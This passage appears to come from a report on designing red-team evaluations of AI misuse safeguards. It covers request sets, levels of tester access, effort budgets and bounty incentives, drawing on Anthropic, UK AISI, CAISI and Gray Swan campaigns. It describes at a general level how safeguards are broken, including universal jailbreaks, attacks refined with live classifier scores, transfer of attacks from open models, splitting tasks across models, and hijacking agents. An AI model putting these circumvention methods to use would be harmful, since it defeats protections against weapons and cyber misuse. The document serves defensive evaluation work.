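Some real requests are too dangerous to show to contractors, because the list would reveal what a weapon-maker needs to know. The developer can substitute questions about a safer topic, such as a harmless microbe that requires similar laboratory work. Safeguards normally allow such questions, so the developer has to train them to block the substitute topic for the test. Clymer and colleagues want evidence that this training was as thorough as the training for the real topic. If it was more thorough, the red team faces stronger safeguards than a real attacker would.

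*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in studies of how much AI helps people do harm. It proposes scoring tasks on several dimensions to measure their similarity, then checking whether results on a safe task predict results on similar ones. Their example of a strong enough link is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. This is a low bar for a release decision, because the safe task could leave unexplained almost three quarters of the variation in results that weren't used to fit the prediction.

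The check is easier for safeguards, because nobody has to carry out the dangerous task. A few cleared employees can try the same jailbreaks on a small number of real requests and on their stand-ins, and compare how often the safeguards block each. If the safeguards block the stand-ins much more often, the red team's result will overstate how well they work.

#### Harmless look-alikes

A system that refused everything would pass any red-team test but be useless. The request set therefore needs a companion list of harmless questions that resemble the harmful ones, to measure wrongful refusals. The developer should run this list on the same version of the safeguards that the red team attacks. GovAI's report recommends publishing the rate of wrongful refusals alongside results for each category of biological risk.

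SecureBio's benchmark is one model for such a list. Fifteen experts with doctorate-level knowledge wrote its 542 prompts by hand and approved them in three rounds. Of these, 249 cover the most dangerous information, which models should withhold from everyone. Another 149 form a middle category for verified researchers, and the remaining 144 are harmless, though some come close to dangerous subjects.

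The 52 models that SecureBio tested refused anywhere from under 10% to almost 100% of the prompts in the dangerous and middle categories. Almost every model answered nearly all the harmless prompts, and the lowest score was 75%. Most wrongful refusals were of questions closely related to dangerous knowledge. Look-alikes should therefore be close to the boundary, because almost any safeguard would do well on easy biology questions.

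A short list of prompts gives only a rough estimate of the refusal rate. Even if a system answers all 144 harmless prompts, it could still wrongly refuse about 2% of similar questions, which would be 20,000 refusals a month if users asked a million of them. The benchmark is also a static test of refusals, and SecureBio lists resistance to jailbreaks only among its plans. A red team could use the prompts as material, but the scores can't replace red-teaming.

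### Free or fixed order

The developer also has to decide whether red-teamers may choose which requests to attempt first. Suppose a set has 30 requests, ten for each of three stages. An answer takes one hour of jailbreaking in the easy stage, three hours in the middle stage and ten in the hard one. With 40 hours, the same red-teamer would get these numbers of answers:

| Rule | If attackers face the hard stage first | If they face it last |
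|---|---|---|
| Free choice of requests | 20 | 20 |
| Random order | About 8 | About 8 |
| The order a real attacker would need | 4 | 20 |
| Equal progress in all stages | 6 | 6 |

Clymer and colleagues let the red team choose freely. Real attackers need particular information at particular times, so free choice gives the red team an advantage. This makes the test conservative, but it can also make adequate safeguards look weak. Free choice also gives red-teamers a reason to avoid the hard stage, and the developer then learns little about it. None of the 20 answers in the example come from that stage.

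The alternatives Clymer and colleagues discuss are less cautious. To follow a real attacker's order, experts sort the requests into rough stages, and red-teamers start at different points so that every stage gets tested. This takes more work and relies on the experts getting the order right. Scoring red-teamers by the stage in which they have the fewest answers encourages them to make equal progress across stages. Clymer and colleagues warn that a random order may be too permissive. In the right-hand column, the attacker would get 20 answers but red-teamers working in random order get about 8, so the test makes the safeguards look stronger than they are.

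The order in which red-teamers attempt the requests hardly matters once someone has a universal jailbreak, because every request then becomes quick. Order matters most when only narrow jailbreaks work against a safeguard. In that case, the best default is probably to let red-teamers choose the order and to report results by stage, since this keeps the cautious count and shows the stages where nobody succeeded.

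### Where a request set fails

When some harms have too many routes for any list to cover, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a harm that is especially easy to get help with, or especially close to harmless use. If red-teamers can't get help with that one, they probably can't get help with the others. But it is hard to know in advance which harm is easiest. For example, a developer who had picked biology as the representative harm for Grok 4.5 would have missed the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in the other four domains.

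Other harms need only one or two answers. For these, the time it takes to unlock 40 requests doesn't matter, and a narrow jailbreak is as bad as a universal one. Even a very high refusal rate gives little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one answer. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is difficult to justify for such harms. They also leave open the problem of harms that happen too fast for the developer to respond.

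In cybersecurity, harmful requests can look exactly like defensive work. OpenAI has said that the two are built on the same foundation, according to the trade publication SC Media. OpenAI says that its model Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find new vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. A company checking its own network and a criminal attacking someone else's could give it nearly the same instructions. The company has permission and the criminal doesn't, but the model usually can't verify this from the text. A request set limited to plainly criminal requests would miss attackers who pretend to be defenders. For those attackers, the claim has to rest on identity checks and monitoring as well as refusals.

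Attackers can also divide a task among several models. They might ask a well-protected model only for the parts that look harmless and get the rest from a model with weak safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes how a general AI system could help someone choose and operate a specialised biological tool, and might increasingly approximate functions that the tool's makers have restricted. A model could therefore contribute to the harm even if the red team can't get it to comply with any request in the set.

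The claim should state which other models and tools the attacker has. Clymer and colleagues let their red team use any tool a novice could get, including other AI models. The developer can then ask how much the tested model adds to what those tools provide.

The answer changes as freely downloadable models improve. The best one in SecureBio's comparison refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts, and SecureBio estimates that such models are about four months behind the leading closed ones in capability. If that estimate holds, a closed model's safeguards may keep a given kind of help out of reach for only a few months. The developer therefore has to update its assumptions about other tools each time it renews the claim.

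## Choosing what access the red team gets

The attacker named in the claim usually has only an ordinary user account. The developer can give a red team much more access, which changes what the result means. If a team with less access than the attacker breaks in, the safeguards are clearly too weak, but its failure to break in is poor evidence that they work. If the team has more access than the attacker, its failure is much better evidence that the safeguards work, but its success might depend on help that no outsider would get.

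### The ladder of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access using terms from software testing. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers the whole system, including the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, data and the findings of the developer's own tests.

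These terms are too coarse for planning a safeguard test, because a team can have black-box access to the model and still know a great deal about its classifiers. The access levels below make finer distinctions.

| Access level | What it adds | What it costs | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user account | The customer's view of the whole product | Bans and limits use up testing time, and testers often can't tell which safeguard stopped them | How long outsiders of similar skill would need to get harmful answers |
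| Written description of the safeguards | Less guesswork about the layers and the policy | A leaked copy would help attackers | Whether the safeguards hold against someone who knows their design |
| Exemption from bans and rate limits | Many more attempts per hour | It removes real safeguards, which then need a test of their own | How well refusals and classifiers hold up without bans |
| View of when a classifier fired | Feedback on every failed attempt | Testers learn faster than an outsider could | Whether the classifiers withstand someone who can see them react |
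| Single safeguards tested alone | Evidence of which layer stops which attack | The developer has to build special versions that differ from the product | How strong one layer is, but not the whole system |
| Unsafeguarded model | A yardstick for jailbroken answers, and a model to practise on | Testers get a dangerous tool | How much of the model's help a jailbreak recovers |
| Internal signals or weights | Stronger automated attacks, and retraining | A leak could give away the model itself | Whether the safeguards survive something close to the worst case |

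A developer can combine these levels freely, for example by handing over the written description but keeping the bans. The amount of detail also matters. A classifier's exact score after each attempt is more useful to a tester than a notice that it fired, because the score shows whether a change helped even if the classifier blocked the answer.

Testing safeguards individually also helps show whether the layers fail independently. Suppose a team runs the same 100 attacks against two layers separately, and ten get past each one. If the misses are unrelated, about one attack should get past both. If six do, the layers share a weakness, and adding a third layer of the same kind might not help much. Someone with an ordinary account would see only the six successes and couldn't tell why they happened.

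### At least what the attacker has

The basic rule, from Clymer and colleagues, is that the red team should have at least as much access as the attacker to the safeguards, the model, and information about both. If the developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards at launch, the red team needs it beforehand. When testing continues after release, red-teamers should be able to find jailbreaks posted online, or buy them on a black market, as easily as an attacker could.

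Following the rule requires listing everything the product offers an outsider. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that some developers let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), and that an attacker could use this to weaken the safeguards. A red team that can only send messages would miss that route. Similarly, if the product shows customers a notice whenever a classifier blocks an answer, the red team must see those notices too.

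A test's design can give red-teamers advantages that are easy to overlook. In the main version of the test by Clymer and colleagues, red-teamers learn how correct each answer is as soon as they submit it. A novice following bad laboratory instructions might need weeks to discover the mistake. But red-teamers have to obey the law, so even a team with generous access to the model may be worse off than a criminal in other ways. When Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, they have experts estimate the effect of illegal methods.

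### Why Google DeepMind would give more

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* goes beyond this minimum. It recommends giving red-teamers extra advantages because an attacker might put in much more effort than the red team. It suggests telling them everything about the safeguards, or loosening the thresholds at which the safeguards trigger.

Outsiders could spend far more time trying to jailbreak a model after release than the red team spent before it. In an invented example, a developer pays eight people for 50 hours each, or 400 hours in total. After release, 2,000 hobbyists spend ten hours each, or 20,000 hours, which is 50 times as much. Most of the hobbyists wouldn't harm anyone, but any one of them could publish a universal jailbreak that others use to do harm. To search as thoroughly, the red team would have to be 50 times as productive per hour, and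 extra access is one of the few ways to get anywhere near that.

Ordinary computer security offers some support for this. The professional security testers interviewed for *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023) overwhelmingly recommended giving testers more inside information, which they said saves time and money and can improve coverage. Clients commonly switch off rate limits or firewalls during some tests to speed up the work. However, the interviewees also reported that red-teaming in their field is almost always black-box, with no help from the target's staff. Information is therefore shared mostly in tests that look for as many holes as possible, and less in exercises that imitate an attacker.

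### Where the argument runs into trouble

Extra access can make a test too severe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes a similar point about capability tests, calling effort beyond a likely attacker's "likely too conservative" and a poor use of resources. Extra access is compatible with that view if it only brings the red team up to the attacker's level, but a developer can't easily tell when the red team has gone past it. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. A company that fails such a test could withhold a safe product or start to ignore the results.

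No one has published an estimate of how much faster a given level of access makes testers, and a verdict can depend on it. Suppose the safeguards have to withstand an outsider for 100 hours, and a red team that sees live classifier scores gets through in 20. If the scores make testers ten times as fast, an outsider would need about 200 hours and the safeguards pass, but if they make testers only three times as fast, an outsider would need about 60 hours and the safeguards fail.

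A developer could estimate how much time extra access saves by giving two equally skilled teams different access to the same frozen version of a safeguard. If the team with live scores needs 12 hours to find a working attack and the team with ordinary accounts needs 60, the scores cut the time by a factor of five. If the second team finds nothing in 200 hours, the factor is probably larger, but one pair of teams is far too few to be sure. The estimate also might not apply to other safeguards. Live scores should help a lot when a product blocks answers without explanation, and much less when it already tells users what happened. Some attacks that use internal signals might be impossible from outside, however many hours a team spends.

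The last problem is that a jailbreak found with privileged access may not work for an outsider, depending on whether that access is needed to use the jailbreak or only to develop it. An attack that requires retraining the model is useless to someone who can't retrain it. But if the testers needed classifier scores only to develop a jailbreak, and the finished version works from a normal account, anyone who obtains it can use it. Outsiders can also sometimes find a substitute for privileged access. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on freely available models and then transferred them.

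The developer can check this by replaying each finished jailbreak from an ordinary account with every safeguard switched on. If the jailbreak fails, the finding is still useful for repairs but shouldn't decide the release. If it works, it doesn't depend on privileged access to run, but the replay doesn't show how long an outsider would take to discover it independently. The hours the privileged team spent are best treated as a rough lower bound on that time, assuming the outsider is no more skilled and doesn't get lucky.

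It is probably best to use both kinds of access at different times. A team with deep access looks for holes while the developer is still repairing the safeguards. The developer then freezes the system, and a fresh team does the timed test with the attacker's access plus a written description of the safeguards. The description makes the test somewhat harsher than real life, but attackers will eventually work out much of what it contains. This arrangement doesn't close the gap between 400 hours and 20,000, but it keeps the number of hours interpretable.

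### What outside testers received in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed public accounts of deep access, both from September 2025, are OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They describe each company's work with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The table compares the access in these cases with what testers had in the 2026 tests discussed earlier.

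| Testers | Target | Access beyond an ordinary account |
|---|---|---|
| UK Institute, 2025 | Biology safeguards of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Prototypes of the safeguards, model variants with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, the reasoning of monitoring models, some safeguards and all account bans switched off |
| UK Institute and CAISI, 2025 | Anthropic's classifiers, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Prototypes, versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, design documents, known vulnerabilities, live classifier scores |
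| CAISI, 2025 | Security of ChatGPT Agent | Early access, followed by a test of the released product |
| UK Institute, 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Live feedback from classifiers, the reasoning of a monitoring model, exact policy wording |
| Four private companies, 2026 | GPT-5.6 | A special interface that mirrored the product |
| FAR.AI, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and other public models | None |

The UK Institute began testing OpenAI's biology safeguards in May 2025 and sent the company more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by fixing its products, changing how it enforces its policies, and training its classifiers further. OpenAI says the access made the red-teaming more efficient and exposed failures that malicious users would have found much harder to reach. It acknowledges that real attackers would not have these tools or a system with bans switched off.

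By the end of that period, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that it would probably detect anyone developing such an attack through its monitoring and eventually ban them. That is plausible, but OpenAI reports no test with bans switched on. The conclusion also applies mainly to the person who develops the jailbreak, since someone who receives a finished one could set off far fewer flags.

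Anthropic's testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model first and then adapt it to increasingly strong safeguards. The unprotected versions also helped them score how harmful the answers were. Anthropic says that the documents let the testers concentrate on the most valuable areas instead of "searching blindly", and that the live scores helped them refine their attacks. One universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards, because patching only that attack would have left the underlying weakness in place.

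The institutes agree that the access was useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls it necessary for the work, and NIST, the American standards agency that CAISI belongs to, says the collaboration led to concrete security improvements. But these reports all come from participants, and none describes a comparison team with ordinary user accounts, so we don't know how many of the dozen or so problems at OpenAI such a team would have found.

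At least some of the useful findings came from testing the complete product. The UK Institute found configuration mistakes that let harmful content in or out without triggering OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI describes this end-to-end testing as especially beneficial. A team that studied only the classifiers could have missed these mistakes, because even a strong classifier can't catch content that never reaches it.

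For ChatGPT Agent, CAISI examined a different question, whether an attacker could hijack another person's agent. The team used early access to understand how the system was built and later attacked the released version, an order similar to the one suggested above. It found two new vulnerabilities that at first looked useless to an attacker. After more analysis, the team combined them with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

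### Is outside access enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A tester can send only a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, so a clean result can't rule out failures. An auditor with black-box access also can't study a system's parts separately, such as an input filter and the model behind it. White-box attacks are often more efficient, and retraining a model can reveal dangerous abilities that its refusals conceal. Casper and colleagues add that a weak audit can be worse than none if it leads the public or regulators to trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

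The argument also covers other kinds of audits, such as those for discrimination and for explaining automated decisions, so not all of it applies to misuse safeguards. If the claim is that an outsider needs at least 100 hours to get past the safeguards, a black-box test measures nearly the right thing. Casper and colleagues also concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that people writing prompts by hand are among the most effective attackers. Their case is much stronger for a broader claim, such as that no low-effort universal jailbreak exists, because a few hundred hours of black-box testing can't support it.

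*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It notes that black-box results show how the system would behave in use, and that this access carries fewer risks than deeper kinds. It does not settle when an auditor needs more. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The configuration mistakes at OpenAI are a good reason to include a black-box test even when the team has inside access.

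### Secrecy and security

Developers have resisted deeper access for years. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They also list self-interested reasons for secrecy, since an audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage a developer's reputation or make it legally liable. They expect developers to keep limiting access unless the law requires them to provide it.

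The security worry is legitimate, though, because an auditor could leak trade secrets or the model itself. A safeguard test adds another risk, since a list of known vulnerabilities is close to a manual for attackers. The RUSI report *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps six types of access against seven security risks, including model theft, stolen login details and access that continues after the test should have ended. It describes a stalemate in which developers restrict access out of security concerns and evaluators lack the information they need. Google supported the project, which covers private evaluators but not government regulators.

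Casper and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the risk:

- The developer runs the auditor's tests on its own servers, so the auditor can use internal signals without ever copying the weights.
- The auditor works at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites in this way.
- Contracts and law impose confidentiality and bar conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

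Casper and colleagues argue that these measures could reduce the risk to the level that companies already accept from employees, who regularly leave for competitors. This is probably right for a few vetted people working on site. Remote access is harder, because some internal signals would let a tester reconstruct parts of the model, and Casper and colleagues admit that designing a flexible, comprehensive and secure interface is still an open problem.

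OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the US federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, partly because the work needs access that no individual state can fully replicate. This would limit how many people see sensitive details, but it would also leave private evaluators and the public more dependent on the government's account of what it found.

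A developer can give testers different levels of access. Two or three vetted people could work on site with the internal signals, while a larger group attacks the product from ordinary accounts. The vetted testers can replay their own jailbreaks from an ordinary account, so the larger group never needs to see those jailbreaks. Hurel and colleagues recommend limiting each evaluator's access to what the work requires and ending it on a set date. These limits matter most for the few people with the deepest access.

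## Setting the effort budget: people, hours, money and incentives

Two teams with identical access can run very different tests if one has a week and the other has a year. Public reports often reduce this effort to a single total. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first large test of classifiers trained on examples that an AI model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden content. The test took more than 3,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak. That total could mean two experts working for most of a year, or 3,000 people working for an hour each.

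A protocol therefore has to fix several quantities separately:

- how many people take part, with what skills, and how much someone has to do to count as a participant;
- how many hours each person works, and who counts them;
- how many weeks the campaign runs, because a real attacker can put a problem aside and come back with a new idea;
- how many queries each person may send;
- which tools they may use, including other AI models, and how much computing they may buy;
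- what the sponsor pays in wages, bonuses and prizes, and for which results;
- when the campaign stops.

### Counting people and hours

Anthropic ran its first test as a bounty programme through the security company HackerOne. It invited 405 people, mostly from about 800 applicants. Fewer than half of those invited, about 183, became active, which meant sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times.

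Participants did not log their hours, so Sharma and colleagues estimated them from usage logs. They divided the programme into short intervals and counted every interval in which a person sent a query. They chose the interval length by matching the totals to the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. This gave an estimate of about 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. "More than 3,000" is therefore at the cautious end of a wide range, although participants may have overstated their hours. On the central estimate, active participants averaged about 26 hours each over two months.

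*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort against a later version at 1,736 hours, but it counts only five-minute intervals that contain a message. If a tester thinks for 20 minutes between messages, three hours of work contain nine messages and count as only 45 minutes. The campaign involved about 198,000 attempts, or one every 32 seconds of counted time. Either the testers used scripts or the method missed a lot of thinking time, and probably both. A sponsor who hires testers can avoid undercounting by asking for timesheets and checking them against the logs.

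### A hundred people for ten hours, or ten for a hundred

Ten testers working 100 hours each and 100 testers working ten hours each both add up to 1,000 hours, but the two groups tend to find different weaknesses. Suppose a jailbreak depends on an unusual idea that one tester in 50 would have on the first day. The group of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one such tester, compared with 18% for the group of ten. If another jailbreak takes any competent tester 30 hours of learning how the classifiers react, everyone in the group of ten will find it, but the testers in the larger group will run out of time.

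Strong safeguards seem to take many hours of individual work to break. Cunningham and colleagues report four universal jailbreaks for an older version of the classifiers, on which testers reported spending an average of 27 hours each. The only universal jailbreak found for the replacement version took 100 hours. A limit of ten hours per person would probably have kept testers from finding most of these. A campaign report should therefore give the median and longest individual effort as well as the total.

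### The published campaigns

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a protected model for a week. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The company then ran further bounties on newer versions, raising the top reward from $15,000 in the first bounty to $25,000 in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* and later to $35,000. One version used a single classifier that read each answer together with the request. The next two screened everything with a classifier that used little compute, then checked whatever looked suspicious with a stronger one.

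The security start-up Gray Swan runs public contests where people compete for prizes by breaking AI models. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that in the first, in September 2024, contestants broke some open models from Chinese companies within minutes, while models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually lasted many hours but no more than about a day.

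The UK AI Security Institute uses its own salaried staff. In his December 2025 talk, Davies said his team needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and over seven hours for another released six months later. These times fit the fortyfold rise in the Institute's trends report. The table below also includes the Institute's 2026 tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

| Campaign | People | Effort | Prizes | What testers had | Outcome |
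|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first bounty, prototype classifiers | About 183 active | About 4,720 hours in two months | Up to $15,000 per report, $95,000 in total | Description of the system, one retry after feedback | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public demonstration, 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 hours in seven days | $55,000 in total | Instant automatic grading | One universal jailbreak |
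| Anthropic bounty, older classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not published | 695,000 queries | Top prize at least $25,000 | Programming interface | Four universal jailbreaks, 27 hours on average |
| Anthropic bounty, single classifier on Claude Opus 4 | Not published | 226,000 queries | Top prize at least $25,000 | Programming interface | One universal jailbreak, 100 hours |
| Anthropic bounty, first two-stage version on Claude Opus 4 | Not published | 569,000 queries | Top prize $35,000 | Also sample questions and grading criteria | No universal jailbreak in the bounty, but outside experts found some |
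| Anthropic bounty, production version on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not published | 1,736 hours, 198,000 queries | Top prize $35,000 | Also sample questions and grading criteria | No universal jailbreak |
| Gray Swan's first contest, 2024 | Community of about 15,000 | Minutes to about a day per model | Not published | Chatbots with their safeguards on | Jailbreaks for models from every vendor |
| Gray Swan's contest, autumn 2026 | Open to the public | Weekly tasks until 2 November | $300,000 | Simulated environments | Tests the hijacking of agents, not misuse |
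| UK Institute, biology, earlier model | Not published | About 10 minutes | None | A public attack the team already knew | Jailbreak |
| UK Institute, biology, model six months later | Not published | Over 7 hours | None | Not published | Jailbreak |
| UK Institute, cyber, GPT-5.5, 2026 | Not published | 6 hours | None | Not published | Universal jailbreak |
| UK Institute, cyber, GPT-5.6, 2026 | Not published | Often within hours, several rounds | None | Live classifier feedback and other inside information | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

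### Which numbers cannot be compared

The discovery times in Anthropic's bounties come only from people who succeeded. In the campaign against the production version, one tester took 30 hours to find a jailbreak that worked on at least six of the eight questions, but all the testers together spent 1,736 hours to produce that one jailbreak. An attacker as good as that tester might need about 30 hours, while a group of average bounty hunters would need far more. The Institute's times are less skewed by this, because its team has eventually jailbroken every model it tried.

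The first two rows are also not evidence that Anthropic's safeguards got weaker between the bounty and the demonstration, because the systems and test conditions differed. The bounty's clean result came from a prototype that would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so the company could hardly have sold it. The production version of 2026 refused about 0.05% of real traffic. The demonstration graded every answer immediately, whereas bounty hunters got feedback on a report and, for most of the programme, one retry. The two tests also used different questions.

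Cunningham and colleagues compare their four later campaigns by the number of serious jailbreaks per thousand queries, counting a jailbreak as serious if it worked on at least six of eight questions. This rate fell from 0.019 for the older classifiers to 0.005 for the production version. Using a rate adjusts for the different numbers of queries but not for changes in the rules. Between the campaigns, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers grading criteria and cut the reward for less universal attacks. The lower reward alone could have reduced the number of reports.

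The production version's rate also comes from a single find. If that version had been as weak as the older classifiers, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 finds on average, and one or none about 12% of the time (assuming finds come at random). That is decent evidence of an improvement over the older classifiers. But at the rate of the two versions in between, 198,000 queries would have produced one find or none almost half the time, so the data hardly show that the production version is better than those two.

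Davies calls time a rough measure. The Institute's seven hours for biology and six hours for GPT-5.5 don't show a decline, because the second figure is for cybersecurity. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours also mixes two kinds of work. The team used an already public attack on the earlier model, so the ten minutes exclude the time spent inventing it. Ten minutes is the right figure for an attacker who can look up the same attack, but it may overstate how much the safeguards improved against new attacks.

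### Smarter models are not much harder to break

Davies presents evidence that a model's general capability is a poor predictor of its resistance to jailbreaks. This weakens the case for spending less on red-teaming a more capable model in the hope that it will recognise harmful requests more easily. The evidence comes from a contest that the Institute ran with Gray Swan, in which people attacked models in many different situations. The models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, explained about 10% of the variation in their resistance (R² = 0.097).

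The talk doesn't give the number of models in the sample, so the statistic is hard to interpret. An R² of 0.097 is a correlation of about 0.31. If there were 20 models, the true correlation could plausibly be between slightly negative and about 0.66. Davies also calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability.

Davies's comparison within one model is a better argument. The team needed about five hours to jailbreak it for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The model's overall capability can't explain this thirtyfold difference. He attributes it to the company's investment in protecting against biological misuse, for example with dedicated classifiers. Jailbreak times also varied across the latest models from different companies, from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

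The hours a campaign needs therefore depend mostly on the safeguards in each domain. A sponsor could spend the first day or two trying known attacks in every domain, then give most of the remaining hours to the domains where nothing worked. Splitting the budget equally would waste most of the share given to a domain whose safeguards testers can break in ten minutes.

### Bounty hunters and hired experts

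In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer uses contractors, who bring proven skill, and a separate pool of testers from a public bounty programme, which brings in a wider range of people and ideas.

Bounty hunters are cheap per hour. Anthropic's first bounty paid $95,000 for about 4,720 hours, or roughly $20 an hour, and the public demonstration paid about $15 an hour. These averages exclude the cost of the staff who ran the programmes. The UK Institute pays up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000) to staff below its senior leaders, according to The Indian Express, which is about $115 an hour for someone who works 1,700 hours a year.

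The low price has a drawback. Bounty hunters who fail get nothing, which can deter skilled people. Suppose someone expects a 5% chance of winning $35,000 after 100 hours of work. The expected pay is $17.50 an hour, so a professional who can earn $100 an hour elsewhere has little reason to take part. As safeguards improve, the chance of winning falls, and the same prize may stop attracting experts and draw only enthusiasts.

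Differences in testers' skill can change the result. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's first two-stage classifiers in 569,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A reader who saw only the bounty's result would have thought that human testers couldn't find a universal jailbreak.

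But credentials are not a perfect guide to talent. The most successful participant in Gray Swan's original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne, and the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. He also said that fewer people are now able and willing to test the newest models, because attacks on agents take more technical skill to set up. Gray Swan now invites its best contestants to join paid testing work. A developer could also use a bounty partly to recruit contractors.

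The two pools also suit different levels of access. Participants in Gray Swan's private contests are vetted and sign confidentiality agreements, and the contests sometimes use models without safeguards. Giving thousands of anonymous bounty hunters the same access would be reckless. For its first bounty, Anthropic had an AI model score applicants on effort, skill and ethics, but a good written application is weak evidence of good intentions.

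### Paying for the right result

Red-teamers should want to break the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues pay contractors a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, and they pay bounty participants only for harmful requests they get the model to answer. The wage keeps contractors working through long stretches without success, and the bonus gives them a reason to keep trying hard.

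Clymer and colleagues also rule out equity in the developer, because a tester with shares gains from a release that a universal jailbreak could delay. Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic who now chairs the UK Institute, sold his stake when he joined for the same reason. Employees are a harder case, since most hold equity and their colleagues are waiting to launch the product. They can still do useful work while the developer is repairing the safeguards, but outsiders should carry out the final timed test. An outside firm may have a subtler conflict if it hopes for another contract. A written bonus formula helps, because the firm then earns more from the current contract if it breaks the safeguards.

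Contractors may also get bored after weeks of refusals and start repeating old ideas. Clymer and colleagues have the developer remove contractors who do much worse than the others, which also motivates those who remain. This works when testers regularly make some progress, but against strong safeguards nearly everyone will score zero. If each competent tester has a 30% chance of finding something in a month, 70% will finish the month with nothing, and firing them would punish bad luck. The developer could instead rank testers on a practice system with known weaknesses. It should also include the hours worked by anyone it removes in the published total and mark those hours separately.

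Testers work toward whatever the sponsor pays for. Anthropic's first bounty paid for answers with at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that testers had little reason to go further and might have found stronger attacks with a better incentive. They also found that the most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and that many of the answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

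In later bounties, Anthropic raised the reward for universal jailbreaks and multiplied it by 1.05 for each additional answer with at least 75% of the unsafeguarded model's detail. It also lowered the reward for attacks that worked on fewer questions. This directs effort towards the most dangerous result, but it can discourage testers from reporting partial results. A tester whose method works on five of eight questions may not bother to report it, although the developer would want to know about it. A modest payment for partial results would probably be worth the cost.

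Prizes that go only to the first winner cause a similar problem. Anthropic initially offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions in the demonstration and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. Once someone wins the prize, everyone else loses the financial reason to continue, so the sponsor learns how long the first success took but not how many other attacks would work. Anthropic did pay the two other people who passed, but they couldn't have counted on that.

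### What automation does to the price of an hour

Hours worked used to indicate roughly how many ideas a person could try, but they no longer do when testers use automated tools. The Indian Express describes a test in which the Institute's team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot.

In an invented example, an expert who costs $115 an hour tries 20 attacks an hour by hand, at $5.75 each. With a tool that sends 2,000 attacks an hour for an extra charge of one cent each, the total is $135 an hour, or about seven cents per attack. Many of the automated attacks will be worse than the handmade ones, so the expert doesn't become 100 times as productive. But a budget of "100 expert hours" means little unless the protocol also specifies the expert's tools.

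Leaving out queries that came too fast for a person to type made little difference in Anthropic's first bounty, where it changed Sharma and colleagues' estimate of the total hours by less than 150. It probably matters more now.

The hours spent on an attack also leave out earlier work on the tools. Davies said in late 2025 that his team had been attacking safeguards for two years and had built more sophisticated systems each time defenders improved. The six hours for GPT-5.5 don't include that preparation. A novice starting from nothing would need much longer, but one who could download a comparable tool might need less, since it would already contain much of the experts' skill.

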